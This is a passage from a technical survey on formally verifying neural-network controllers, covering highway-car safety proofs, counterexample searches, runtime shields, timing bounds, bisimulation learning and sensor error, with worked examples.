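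Prebet and colleagues close it with a second envelope. This program gives the three scores arbitrary values, translates the highest into an acceleration, and applies the same safety test as before. They then prove that the system with this program refines the original system, once the original has three extra variables with arbitrary values. Their lemma reads

model(ctrl_NN) ≤ (y₁ := \*; y₂ := \*; y₃ := \*; model(ctrl_e)),

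where ≤ means "refines", ctrl_e is the original envelope and ctrl_NN the version with scores. The original system never reads the scores, and refinement here compares reachable states, so it is enough to guess their final values once at the start. The safety theorem for driving behind another car then carries over almost for free.

KeYmaera X checked all of these proofs:

| What the proof establishes | Seconds | Proof steps |
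|---|---|---|
| The condition for driving behind holds throughout the cars' motion | 21.4 | 15,378 |
| The condition for driving ahead holds throughout the cars' motion | 14.5 | 17,456 |
| The original envelope is safe behind another car | 14.7 | 21,068 |
| The original envelope is safe ahead of another car | 16.4 | 25,689 |
| The controller with scores refines the original controller | 4.1 | 2,446 |
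| The system with scores refines the original system | 2.9 | 3,716 |
| The system with scores is safe behind another car | 1.2 | 24,942 |
| The simplified network query is equivalent to the full one | 104.6 | 11,902 |

The times add up to about three minutes, but they cover only running the finished proof scripts. People first had to find the invariants and write the scripts. The step counts include shared lemmas, so adding them would count some steps more than once.

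The last proof took longest because the full query includes clocks and accelerations that the network never receives. Prebet and colleagues removed them under stated assumptions, such as that the surrounding software translates the scores correctly. The simplified query always permits braking, so a counterexample is a state where the ego car could still brake safely but the network idles or accelerates with too little room.

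### The first network

The first network had two layers of 256 ReLUs, according to slides by Prebet and colleagues. In 1,000 simulated runs with the simulator's default traffic, it never crashed. NCubeV then took 3.6 hours to search the two-car case exhaustively and returned 14,917 counterexample regions. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in default traffic, and braking would have avoided every one. There were 3,593 crashes when the car ahead made an emergency stop.

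Prebet and colleagues also compared the bare network with a monitored version and a shielded version. Each entry below covers 1,000 runs from starting states inside the invariant. A higher reward means better driving by the simulator's measure. In the braking runs, the ego car could decelerate only at B_min.

| Car ahead | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default traffic | 17.63 ± 0.21, no crashes | 16.72 ± 0.32, no crashes | 17.63 ± 0.21, no crashes |
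| Emergency braking | 5.44 ± 1.27, 99.6% crashed | 16.47 ± 0.05, no crashes | 16.47 ± 0.05, no crashes |

The monitor lost some reward in default traffic because it can only respond to a forbidden action by braking. The shield could idle instead, and did so in 6.3% of time steps, losing no reward compared with the network alone. The shielded car stayed safe without driving noticeably worse, unlike the cruise-control cars that fell behind.

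### A second network, trained on emergency stops

The crashes suggested that the first network's training had included too few emergencies. For the second, Prebet and colleagues started 80% of training runs inside the invariant and gave the other cars a 15% chance per control round of beginning an emergency stop. They also shrank the network to two layers of 16 neurons to make verification easier, and set B_min equal to B_max to simplify the task.

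The new network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car, with a reward of 16.08 ± 0.07. Yet NCubeV found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in default traffic and 8,713 with emergency braking. The region counts don't show that the new network was only slightly better than the first, because this search covered two to five cars and assumed different brakes. The number of regions is also a poor measure of how much of the state space they fill.

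A network can pass 1,000 random tests and still crash thousands of times when it starts from states those tests are unlikely to draw. If its true crash rate were 0.3%, 1,000 independent runs would all be crash-free only about 5% of the time. Passing is therefore decent evidence of a low crash rate, but only for starting states drawn the same way. NCubeV searched for bad states wherever the specification allows them, including those a random draw would rarely produce. The first network is the clearest example, with no crashes in random default runs and 538 in the same traffic when it started from states the verifier had picked.

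The verifier's result is limited because starting a simulation in a bad state does not show that a car on an ordinary trip would ever reach that state. The specification still requires safety from all of these states, so neither network meets it, and the study did not produce a highway network certified to drive without a monitor or shield.

### Where specification, simulator and model disagree

Much of the trouble came from the simulator, highway-env, which did not match the challenge's written specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. For the agents supplied with the challenge, "brake" lowered a target speed, which a simple low-level controller then tried to reach. A car driving at 10 with a target of 20 would therefore respond to "brake" by lowering the target to 15 and speeding up. Prebet and colleagues had to change this setting and train new networks before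 their proofs could apply.

The traffic was also too gentle. The other cars rarely brake hard because the simulator moves them with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula designed for studying congestion. The ego car always had full braking power in training, although the specification allows less, and training runs seemed to start from only a small part of the permitted states.

Some cars also crashed despite braking fully from a state that was safe according to the proof, which was another mismatch. This happened in 181 default simulations and 40 with emergency braking. The simulator uses Euler's method, which approximates motion over small time steps. With finer steps, these crashes disappeared, but in almost all cases the crash caused by the network's own action remained.

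A simulator's step size can cause a crash in the simulation that would not happen in reality. Suppose the simulator moves each car at its old speed for a step of h seconds and then updates the speed. A car braking steadily from speed v then travels about vh/2 too far. Let the ego car brake from 30 metres per second and the car ahead from 10, both at 5 metres per second squared. The true distance between them shrinks by 80 metres. With 10 steps per second it shrinks by 81, and with 100 steps by 80.1. If the cars are 5 metres long and start 85.5 metres apart, they stop safely in reality and in the simulation with 100 steps per second, but collide in the one with 10.

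These mismatches also weaken the result for the shield. Justified Speculative Control normally restricts the network only while the observed motion fits the model, and in highway-env this rule would have switched the shield off in most of the state space. Prebet and colleagues replaced the rule with a check that the current state lies in the invariant, and loosened the speed limits in that check because the simulator sometimes exceeded them. They describe the crashes as provably avoided, but the proof covers only cars that move as modeled, and the simulated cars deviated slightly. The absence of crashes in 2,000 shielded runs is therefore encouraging, but experimental rather than proven.

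Prebet and colleagues took the written specification as correct and blamed the simulator, but they acknowledge that this choice is not always justified. If the real car had used target speeds, the right response would have been to write a new model.

### What has to be proved again after retraining

Retraining can invalidate a mapping that reads particular units, but not an envelope. The work that remains depends on what has changed and on whether a monitor or an offline check applies the envelope:

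| What changes | With a monitor or shield | With an offline check only |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or layer sizes | Nothing to prove again | Run the network query again |
| Constants such as T or L | Put the new values in the monitor | Run the query with the new values |
| What an action does | New model, envelope and proofs | New model, envelope and proofs, then the query |

The second row works because the highway proofs treat the constants as symbols and hold for any values that meet the stated assumptions. Reusing the proofs in the offline column seems to save little computing time, because they take three minutes to run, while the query that must be repeated after retraining took hours. A query that finds no counterexample is often quicker than one that lists them all. Reuse mainly saves the human work of building the model and finding its invariant.

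Retraining also does not guarantee a better result on the next query. Kresse and colleagues fine-tuned cruise controllers for another 200,000 steps with a method that rewards safe trajectories. Some controllers then earned much less reward, and all of them had some crashes, even in simulation.

Incremental verification aims to reuse results from the previous version, which is easiest when a change is local. If a new controller gives the same outputs as the old one outside some region, only that region needs a new envelope check, because the check treats each state separately. Closed-loop reachability results are harder to reuse, since a changed action affects all later states. After a repair, ReachECO keeps the reachable sets from before the first affected time step and recomputes the rest. An engineer can see exactly which cells ReachECO has changed, whereas ordinary retraining can alter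 a ReLU network's output everywhere.

For that case, one can use a bound on how much the outputs changed. Differential verification aims to prove such bounds by comparing two networks directly. The robustness result of Teuber and colleagues suggests how to apply them. They check that a network's output satisfies the monitor even after any error of size up to δ, and use this margin to cover rounding in the hardware. Because the check holds whatever the source of the error, a retrained network whose outputs stay within δ of the old one's throughout the invariant also satisfies the monitor, without a new envelope query.

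For the vehicle on a line with the network v = 1 − 1.5 ReLU(p) and T = 0.5, an error ε in the output makes p + Tv equal to 0.25p + 0.5 + 0.5ε. This is positive for every p > 0 as long as ε is at least −1, so any retrained network whose output stays within 1 of this one's is safe. Changing the constant from 1 to 0.8 lowers the output by 0.2, which is within the bound at every position. Changing the weight from −1.5 to −1.6 shifts the output by 0.1p, which is within the bound only up to p = 10, so positions beyond that need a separate check.

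Verifying the first network with a margin takes some extra time. For a cruise-control network with 256 ReLUs, the query took 2 minutes without a margin and 9.3 minutes with a margin of 1.0 in the acceleration. For a version that chooses among three actions, a margin of 0.01 in the scores added almost no time to a one-minute query. However, a training run meant to correct thousands of bad decisions would probably change the scores by more than 0.01. The method suits small updates and compressed copies of a network better than a change like the one between the two highway networks.

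## Timing requirements when the lower level is a network

The proofs for the vehicle on a line and for the highway car assume that the controller runs at least every T seconds. In the vehicle model of Prebet and colleagues, the chosen velocity also takes effect immediately. Both assumptions concern the computer and the wiring around the network, so analyzing the network's weights cannot establish them. If they are false, a network that passed its check can still cause a crash.

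### Exact durations, upper bounds and order

ASTRAL preserves timing strictly. Kolano and colleagues' parallel version leaves lower-level durations free, but the mapped end of each upper-level transition must come exactly one mapped duration after its mapped start. The designer can choose that duration, as with the circuit's 3 time units, but no single value fits a network that takes 60 milliseconds on one run and 80 on the next.

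A control envelope has a looser timing requirement. It sets only an upper bound, T, which is enough for safety because running the controller early does no harm. Exact durations matter when another component relies on them, as the adder relied on both products arriving at the same time.

Engineers can turn an upper bound on computation time into an exact duration by holding each action until the next period starts. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues describe this scheme, called logical execution time, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*. It delays every action, but each decision then takes exactly one period, provided that the computation finishes within it.

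If computations overlap, the order in which they start and finish also matters. Suppose one processor core computes −3 from an observation at p = 2, while another computes −0.75 from a later observation at p = 0.5. If the older result arrives last, it replaces the newer one, and the vehicle reaches 0 a sixth of a second later. This can happen even if both computations meet their time limits. The software can prevent it by discarding any result based on an older observation than the one already in use.

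### Where a control cycle spends its time

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sensing delay | Time from capturing the plant's state to delivering it to the network |
| Inference time | Time to compute the network's output |
| Actuation delay | Time from the output to its effect on the plant |
| Jitter | Variation in these times or in the interval between runs |
| Missed deadline | A run whose output is not ready when the schedule needs it |

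The three delays add up to the age of the information behind an action when it takes effect. The envelope's T instead limits the interval between consecutive actions. A system could issue a new action every 0.1 seconds and still base each one on a camera image that is a second old.

A fixed feed-forward network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so its operation count is nearly constant. A decision tree's running time depends on the path an input takes, so *WCDT* (2025) minimizes the time of the slowest path. The running time of large or iterative models can also vary. A model that writes out its reasoning before acting needs more computation for a longer text, and an optimization loop may run until its answer stops improving. Capping the number of rounds restores a time bound, but the output must then satisfy the controller monitor even when the cap stops the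 computation early.

### Measured times and proved bounds

Hardware can make the running time vary even when the number of operations doesn't. Modern processors predict which instructions come next, reorder them and keep recently used data in fast memory, and the operating system may interrupt a program at any moment. *Petri Net Description of Biological Neural Circuits for Fast Hardware Prototyping* (2026) compares timers in 10,000 trials. The worst error was 1 microsecond on a simple microcontroller and about 905 microseconds on a Linux PC.

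Whether such an error matters depends on the control period. An error of 905 microseconds is negligible in the vehicle's half-second cycle but would use up most of a 1-millisecond cycle. *Jiao* (2026) reports on a robot arm with a 1-millisecond cycle, where the worst timing error was 321.5 microseconds in the ordinary setup and 32.8 microseconds after the designers isolated the control software from other programs.

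These are the worst values anyone observed, and a longer run might produce worse ones. Static analysis instead computes a bound on the worst-case execution time from the program and a model of the processor. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, did both for an image network of the GoogleNet type, using code intended for certification in aircraft:

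| Processor cycles | One core | Four cores |
|---|---|---|
| Computed bound | 29.0 billion | 26.8 billion |
| Measured, ten runs | 2.42 billion | 2.22 billion |

The computed bound is about twelve times the measured time, but this ratio doesn't show how pessimistic the analysis is, because the tool did not support the test chip and the bound applies to a different one. The bound also leaves delays from cores competing for memory to a safety margin. Ten runs are too few to rule out longer times, and in one of them a layer took about twice as long as in the others.

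At a billion clock cycles per second, the measured run on one core would take 2.4 seconds, far too long for the vehicle's half-second control cycle. The first highway network is much smaller, with about 66,000 multiplications between its two layers of 256 units. At one multiplication per clock cycle, these take 66 microseconds. If a network is small enough for an envelope check, processing camera images is therefore more likely to be the slow part of the control cycle.

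When static analysis is too difficult, engineers can estimate an execution time limit that a run exceeds only with a stated probability. *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation* (2025) proposes a method for heavy-tailed execution times, in which extreme values are relatively common, and notes that such execution times occur in real driving systems. But a refinement proof needs the limit to hold on every run. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the limit, a controller that runs 20 times per second has about a 7% chance of at least one overrun in an hour, assuming independent runs.

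### The vehicle with a late controller

For the vehicle on a line, we can calculate exactly how much lateness is safe. Write the network's output as v = −kp for positive p, where k is called the gain. If the vehicle starts a cycle at p and holds this velocity, after t seconds it is at

p − kpt = p(1 − kt).

This is positive up to time T exactly when kT < 1, so the gain must stay below 1/T. At T = 0.5 seconds, the limit is 2, as in the envelope check. If slow inference lengthens the cycle to 1 second, the limit falls to 1, and the network with gain 1.5 takes the vehicle to p − 1.5p = −0.5p, which violates the specification even though the weights are the same. With this gain, the cycle must be shorter than two-thirds of a second, so a controller that normally runs every 0.5 seconds can be up to about 0.17 seconds late.

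A late action can be dangerous even if the controller never misses a run. Under logical execution time, the velocity computed from one position applies during the next period. If pₙ is the position at the start of period n, then

pₙ₊₁ = pₙ − kTpₙ₋₁.

With k = 1.5 and T = 0.5, a vehicle that starts at rest at position 1 has successive positions 1, 1, 0.25 and −0.5. It crosses 0 even though every computation finishes on time.

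To find the safe gains for a vehicle starting at rest, let r be the ratio of each position to the previous one. This ratio starts at 1, and the next ratio is always 1 − kT/r. If kT is at most 1/4, then whenever r is at least 1/2, the next ratio is too, so the position stays positive. If kT is greater than 1/4, the ratio falls at every step by at least 2√(kT) − 1, which is positive, so the vehicle eventually reaches or passes 0. The gain can therefore be at most 1/(4T), or 0.5 in this example, which is a quarter of the limit without the one-period delay.

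Instead of retraining the network, the software can give it a predicted position, p + Tv, where v is the velocity in force until the new action takes effect. With the original gain of 1.5, the positions are then 1, 1, 0.25, 0.0625. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) uses predictions in this way for a safety filter. Its guarantee requires an assumption about commands sent but not yet applied, because the filter can no longer change them. The plant stays in the safe set if the prediction errors are small, and near it if they are larger.

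### When the controller misses a deadline

Xu and colleagues argue that guaranteeing every deadline is increasingly hard, and that planning for extremely rare delays is often too pessimistic. A *weakly-hard* constraint permits a limited number of missed deadlines, such as two in any 300 consecutive runs. The effect of a miss depends on what the actuator does when it happens. Under a "hold" policy the actuator repeats the last action, and under a "zero" policy it receives zero.

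For the vehicle with gain 1.5, one miss under "hold" stretches the cycle to 1 second and takes the vehicle to −0.5p. Under "zero", the vehicle stops at 0.25p and waits, so it tolerates any number of misses. The substituted zero counts as an action, and the envelope always permits standing still. Zero would not always be permitted for the highway car, because its network chooses an acceleration and zero would make the car coast. The envelope forbids coasting if the car ahead is too close, so the substitute would have to be braking.

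Under "hold", m consecutive misses stretch the interval to (m + 1)T, and the vehicle's gain must be below 1/((m + 1)T). A limit of two misses in 300 allows both to be consecutive, so the interval can reach 1.5 seconds and the gain must be below 2/3. An envelope proof can cover such misses without new theory if it uses the longest possible interval as T, but this makes the controller more cautious. In the earlier example of two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, raising T from 1 to 2 seconds increases the distance required for coasting from 45 to 65 metres, and for accelerating from 70 to 125 metres.

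This approach treats every cycle as if it might be the longest. To use the fact that misses are rare, a proof has to track recent ones. For two misses in 300, the smallest exact state machine that does this has about 45,000 states. *Over-approximation of weakly-hard constraints for control systems verification (Extended)* (de Maeyer, Hermanns and Maggio, 2026) constructs a smaller machine and proves that it simulates the exact one. The smaller machine accepts every permitted pattern of misses and some others, so a controller that is safe for all the patterns it accepts is also safe for the permitted ones. The paper verifies systems for which existing tools gave no answer, but it does not cover neural controllers.

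Results for neural controllers with irregular timing mostly concern stability, meaning that the plant settles at a target. In *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a rule to determine when the network receives a new observation, and hold its last output in between. They compute a region of starting states from which the plant still settles, and demonstrate the method on an inverted pendulum. Their rule sets the gaps between observations based on the plant's behavior, whereas a processor can miss a deadline at the worst possible moment.

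Stability also doesn't guarantee safety. A linear controller that applies v = −1.5p everywhere, with a cycle of 1 second, moves the vehicle from p to −0.5p, then to 0.25p and so on towards 0. It is stable, but it violates p > 0 in the first cycle.

Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, prove stability for a linear plant under a constant delay of any length. They enclose the network between two linear functions and require, among other things, that no state variable ever becomes negative. The vehicle's safety requirement is similar, but the vehicle correctly fails their test. Even if its network reacted continuously, a 1-second delay would let it drive at −1.5p for a whole second. Its safety depends on a bound on the delay, so no certificate can cover all delays. The literature still seems to lack a proof that uses the rarity of misses to show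 that a neural controller stays safe under a weakly-hard constraint.

### Timed simulation and a time budget

Lynch and Vaandrager's forward simulations match each lower-level step with upper-level steps. In the timed version, when time passes at the lower level, the same amount must pass at the upper level, and visible actions must occur at the same moments at both levels. The upper level may permit an action at any moment within a range, so the two levels don't need equal internal durations.

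A constructed example shows how this works for a controller. The upper level requires a new action within 500 milliseconds of the last one. The lower level goes through four stages, with these time limits:

| Stage | Limit in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the next run | 50 |
| Sensing | 50 |
| Inference | 300 |
| Actuation | 50 |

Let x be the time since the last action and R the most time the remaining stages can take. The simulation relation is x + R ≤ 500. Right after an action, x is 0 and R is 450. As time passes, x grows as fast as R shrinks, and if a stage finishes early, R drops by the unused time. The inequality therefore always holds, and the next action arrives in time. The proof uses only one fact about the network, its limit of 300 milliseconds.

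This limit on computing time can be divided further, even though the network has no stated parts. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that engineers cannot refine system requirements at the level of the network. That is an obstacle for requirements on what the network does, but computing time is easier to divide. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues bound the time of each layer, assign the layers to processor cores and combine the bounds, without knowing what any layer is for. In their figures, two layers that the cores could not share account for 83% of the single-core bound, which is why four cores helped so little.

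Such sums are valid only if the worst times of the parts determine the worst time of the whole. On some processors, a step that finishes early can change the order of later steps and make the whole run slower. *MultiVic* (2025) describes a processor for neural networks that avoids this problem, though its schedule still depends on an assumed worst case for main memory.

Dividing the inference time can help establish the 300-millisecond limit, but safety depends on the whole pipeline. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey, describes how a burst of data from a laser scanner can delay the camera and then planning and actuation. It calls for explicit timing contracts across sensing, inference and control. Checking the network's outputs can't replace these contracts, because *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) finds that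 stable outputs and reliable timing are independent properties.

A budget also lets engineers choose a network to fit the time available. *Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a radar system with several operating profiles, and the design selects the most accurate one whose worst-case time meets the deadline. The time bounds are meant to hold for every input, but they assume a single thread, a fixed processor frequency and isolation from other programs. Engineers can also set a separate allowance for jitter. For linear controllers, *Robust Control Design for LTI Systems with Sampling-Time Jitter* (2026) makes the permitted jitter a design parameter, so engineers can trade tolerance of irregular timing against normal performance.

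Retraining usually doesn't change the timing budget, because new weights in the same layers require the same number of operations unless the software saves time by skipping zeros. The 300-millisecond inference limit and the timed simulation therefore remain valid. A larger network needs a new inference limit, and if that limit is at most 350 milliseconds, the total still fits within 500.

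## Finding a mapping by learning and then proving it

Each refinement proof so far started from a mapping or an envelope that a person wrote. If nobody knows enough about a system to write one, one program can fit a candidate mapping to sample states, and another can check all states at once for any where the mapping fails.

### The loop between learner and verifier

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the general scheme, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A learner proposes a candidate that works on a finite set of samples. A verifier then searches the entire state space for a state where the candidate fails. The verifier is usually an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a formula containing arithmetic. If the verifier finds a failing state, the learner adds it to the samples and tries again. If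 the verifier proves that no such state exists, the candidate is correct everywhere and the loop ends.

A constructed variant of the vehicle on a line shows the loop at work. The network is now v = 1 − 3 ReLU(p), the controller runs exactly every 0.5 seconds, and a vehicle that reaches 0 or less stays where it is. From a positive position p, the next position is

p + 0.5(1 − 3p) = 0.5 − 0.5p.

This vehicle is safe from some starting positions but not from others. The learner has to sort the positive positions into classes whose members have the same future. It starts with one sample, p = 0.4, which moves to 0.3.

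| Round | Candidate classes | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All positive positions together | 2 moves to −0.5, but 0.4 stays positive |
| 2 | Below 1.5; 1.5 and above | 1.2 moves to −0.1, but 0.4 stays positive |
| 3 | Below 1; 1 and above | None |

The third candidate is correct because every position between 0 and 1 leads to one between 0 and 0.5, and every position of 1 or more leads to 0 or less. The finished mapping has three classes: "safe" and "crashed", which each lead back to themselves, and "doomed", which leads to "crashed". The "safe" class is an inductive invariant that nobody had to supply.

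The proof consists only of the verifier's last check, which covers all positions and does not depend on the samples. It would be the same if the learner had reached the third candidate by luck, with a neural network or through a bug. A poor learner wastes time, but it can't get a wrong mapping accepted. One still has to trust the solver, the formula that describes the plant and the network, and the interface mapping that determines which positions count as crashed.

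In this example, the learner had to find the threshold 1 exactly. Any threshold between the largest safe sample and the smallest unsafe one fits the samples, so with real-valued positions the counterexamples could keep getting closer to 1 and the loop might never end. If positions were whole numbers of centimetres, only finitely many thresholds would remain, so the loop would have to end.

### Bisimulation learning

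*Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer, 2024) introduced this way of finding mappings. The mapping is a state classifier, a function f that assigns each state to one of finitely many classes. States in the same class must look the same from outside and then visit the same sequence of classes, though they may take different numbers of steps.

The classes form a small finite system, the quotient. An ordinary model checker, which explores every behaviour of a finite system, can test the quotient against the specification. The classifier is a refinement mapping from the original system to the quotient. It is also a bisimulation, so any violation in the quotient corresponds to a real one in the original system.

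One of their examples is a program that takes two integers and keeps subtracting the smaller from the larger until they are equal. From (6, 4) it goes to (2, 4) and then stops at (2, 2). From (−3, −5) it goes to (2, −5), then (7, −5), and never stops. The learned classifier sorts the pairs into three classes: equal pairs, where the program has finished; unequal pairs of positive numbers, from which it will finish; and pairs from which it never will.

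Some positive pairs need many more steps than others, so the proof must show that none of them stays in its class forever. It can do this with a ranking function, which assigns each state a natural number that must decrease at every step inside the class. Here x + y works, and it takes the values 10, 6 and 4 in the first run. Natural numbers cannot decrease forever, so the program must eventually leave the class.

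Write T(s) for the state after s, g(c) for the class that follows class c in the quotient, and h_c for the ranking function of c. The verifier checks two conditions for every state s and every pair of different classes c and d:

- If f(s) = c and g(c) = d, then either f(T(s)) = d, or f(T(s)) = c and h_c(T(s)) < h_c(s).
- If f(s) = c and f(T(s)) = d, then g(c) = d.

Under these conditions, each state either moves to the correct next class or stays in its current class with a lower rank. As in other refinement proofs, both conditions involve only a state and its successor.

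Abate and colleagues use a decision tree as the classifier. Its top nodes test visible facts, such as whether x equals y, so states that look different can't be in the same class. Each lower node compares a weighted sum of the variables with a threshold, and the learner picks the weights and thresholds. If no choice fits the samples, the program adds a layer to the tree, which doubles the number of available classes.

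The first benchmarks were protocols that synchronize drifting clocks. Dividing time more finely gives the system more states. The table compares the method with the faster of the model checker nuXmv's two modes on a correct version of one protocol. Times are in seconds, with a limit of 500, and the learning times are averages over ten runs.

| Time steps per second | States | nuXmv: clocks stay close | nuXmv: clocks keep synchronizing | Bisimulation learning: both |
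|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 million | 1.8 | 31 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 250 million | 193 | timeout | 1.6 |

Dividing time more finely hardly increases the learning time, because it adds states without making the quotient much more complicated. On 12 programs with unbounded integers, the method took between 0.2 and 4.2 seconds on average, about as long as specialized tools. Those tools only determine whether a program stops on all inputs, whereas the quotient identifies the inputs on which it stops. The benchmarks suit the method because these systems go through many steps without a visible change and still have small quotients.

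### Systems with several possible next steps

In the 2024 method, every state has exactly one successor. That rules out a car ahead that may or may not brake. Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Bisimulation Learning*, allow up to k successors per state, for some fixed k. The rank r now depends on two states. Suppose s and t are in the same class and s can move to s′. At least one of the following must then hold:

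- t has a successor in the same class as s′, so it can match the move at once.
- s′ is still in the class of s, and r(s′, s′) < r(s, s). The move is then invisible, and such moves cannot go on forever.
- t has a successor t′ in its own class with r(s′, t′) < r(s′, t). It cannot match the move yet, but it gets closer to a state that can.

This rule comes from interactive theorem proving, where people constructed the relation by hand. The limit k makes the rule suitable for a solver, because "t has a successor such that" becomes a list of at most k alternatives. The limit also excludes the original vehicle model, where a state has infinitely many successors because the controller may run at any real-valued time up to T. To use the rule, an engineer would have to allow only finitely many times and justify that restriction separately.

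After the classifier passes the check, further solver queries build the quotient. Class c gets an arrow to a different class d if some state in c has a successor in d. It gets an arrow to itself only if every state in c has a successor in c. The rule for self-arrows is stricter because the system may be able to stay in a class for a while but eventually have to leave. A self-arrow would let the quotient stay there forever, which the real system cannot do.

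Because the two systems have the same choices, the quotient also preserves properties about what remains possible, such as "the program can always still stop". Abate and colleagues tested such properties on 22 programs with infinitely many states. Their method built a quotient for 21 of them, each in under 1.5 seconds on average. The only competing tool for this task, T2, timed out on 17 of the 93 formulas. Two of the published comparisons give conflicting times. One lists a timeout for program P4 and 1.14 seconds for term-loop-nd-y, while the other lists 1.31 seconds for P4 and a timeout for term-loop-nd-y. For properties of single runs, established tools were often at least as fast.

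Neither paper tests a neural controller. The closest benchmarks are small integer programs in which two robots must not collide. The 2024 paper leaves continuous states and the use of neural networks as classifiers to future work. For a learned controller, the formula for T(s) would have to include the whole network. The conditions for several successors compare two states, so each query would contain at least two copies of the network. That is a serious obstacle if 270 ReLUs were already near the limit for a check with one copy.

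The loop does have an advantage after retraining. The old classifier is a natural first candidate, and one round of checking shows whether it still works. If it doesn't, the old counterexamples are still useful samples, because they are states whose successors the learner can recompute with the new weights.

### When no finite quotient exists

The loop cannot succeed on some very simple systems. Abate and colleagues give the example of a counter that goes down by 1 until it reaches 0 and then stays there. An observer sees only whether the number is zero, odd, or even and positive. The observer sees "even, odd, zero" when the counter starts at 2, and "odd, even, odd, zero" when it starts at 3. Every starting number produces a different sequence, so each number needs its own class, and there is no finite bisimulation for any algorithm to find. The learner keeps adding layers to its tree and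 never finishes.

An endless loop looks the same as a search that needs one more layer, and no algorithm can tell the two apart for every infinite system. In principle, the loop always ends if the number of states is finite.

When bisimulation learning fails, a refinement mapping to a suitable safety specification may still exist, because refinement requires only that the specification allow every run of the system. For example, the counter's states can be grouped into three classes, "even", "odd" and "zero", where "even" leads to "odd", "odd" leads to "even" or "zero", and "zero" leads to itself. This small system allows every run of the counter, but also a run that alternates between even and odd forever. It is therefore not a bisimulation, but it still proves that the counter never goes straight from a positive even number to 0.

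### Mappings with a bounded error

A simple model of a plant rarely matches the real plant exactly. Abate describes a standard remedy, bounding the distance between the two and then proving a stricter specification for the model. For example, if the model's position always stays above 0.1 and within 0.1 of the vehicle's position, the vehicle's position stays above 0. Alternatively, the error can be added to the model as extra nondeterminism, leaving the specification unchanged.

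A simulation function tracks the error as the systems move. Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, define it for a simple system with state x₁ and a complex one with state x₂. It is a function V(x₁, x₂) that is never negative and meets two conditions:

- The distance between the two systems' outputs is at most γ(V), where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0.
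- V falls at a rate of at least α(V), where α is also increasing and zero at 0, as long as the simple system gets its inputs through a fixed translation of the complex system's inputs.

So V bounds the visible error, and the error decays to zero. For example, if a vehicle at p₂ moves with velocity u₂ and a simple copy at p₁ moves with velocity u₂ + 2(p₂ − p₁), then V = (p₂ − p₁)² falls at the rate 4V. The distance between them is √V, so if p₁ − √V is positive, p₂ is positive too.

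Bousias and colleagues use this idea to transfer a safety certificate. Someone first finds a control barrier function b₁ for the simple system, with b₁ ≥ 0 on the safe set. For each complex state x₂, let Π(x₂) be the simple state that makes V smallest. The barrier function for the complex system is then

b₂(x₂) = b₁(Π(x₂)) − φ(V(Π(x₂), x₂)).

Π serves as the refinement mapping, V measures its error, and the increasing function φ converts that error into a margin. The complex system must keep b₂ ≥ 0, which is stricter than b₁(Π(x₂)) ≥ 0 wherever the error is positive.

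The margin has to grow fast enough with the error. If β(b₁) is the fastest rate at which b₁ may fall and r(s) bounds the effect of Π not following the simple dynamics exactly, the condition is

φ′(s) α(s) ≥ β(φ(s)) + r(s) for every s ≥ 0.

This inequality has only one variable, s, no matter how many variables the plant has. At runtime, a filter changes the actions of any controller, including a learned one, only as much as needed to keep b₂ from falling too fast.

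However, the proof has a gap. A barrier function guarantees that *some* input keeps the simple system safe, but the proof applies the safety inequality to every input. Closing the gap would require showing that the complex system can always produce an input whose translation is safe. This is not guaranteed for the quadrotor in the experiment, because its simple model is a point that can immediately accelerate in any direction, whereas a real quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways.

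In the simulation, the planned path would have hit obstacles, and the filter kept the quadrotor clear of them. But Π copies the quadrotor's position and velocity, so the error at Π(x₂) and the margin are both 0. The experiment therefore demonstrates transfer through an exact mapping but does not test the shrinking of the safe set. Bousias and colleagues note that simulation functions can be hard to derive for complex systems and hope to learn them from data.

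### The vehicle with an imprecise sensor

A sensor error can defeat an offline proof just as it can defeat a run-time monitor. Take the original vehicle with the network v = −1.5 ReLU(p) and T = 0.5, but suppose its sensor gives a reading m that can differ from p by up to 0.1. The network now computes v = −1.5 ReLU(m). The worst case is m = p + 0.1, which takes the vehicle after half a second to

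p − 0.75(p + 0.1) = 0.25p − 0.075.

This is positive only if p is above 0.3. At p = 0.2 with a reading of 0.3, the network outputs −0.45 and the vehicle moves to −0.025. Starting farther away does not prevent a negative position. From p = 1, an exact reading moves the vehicle to 0.25, and a reading of 0.35 then moves it to −0.0125.

Subtracting 0.1 from the reading before it enters the network restores the guarantee. The corrected input m − 0.1 is never greater than p. So for every positive p, ReLU(m − 0.1) is at most p, the velocity is at least −1.5p, and

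p + Tv ≥ p − 0.75p = 0.25p > 0.

The invariant is still p > 0, and the network keeps its weight of −1.5. One can build the subtraction into the network as a constant inside its ReLU. However, the vehicle makes less progress, because it no longer gets arbitrarily close to 0. It approaches 0.1 with exact readings and 0.2 if every reading is 0.1 too low.

The correction works because this network drives more slowly towards 0 when its input is smaller. A larger network might speed up at some smaller inputs, so an engineer would have to check it for all possible readings:

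p > 0 ∧ |m − p| ≤ 0.1 → p + Tv⁺ > 0,

where v⁺ is the network's output for the reading m, including any correction. This is the earlier envelope query with one more variable. It covers every state and every permitted error, so the result is a proof in the full sense, provided that the sensor's error never exceeds 0.1.

### Retrenchment

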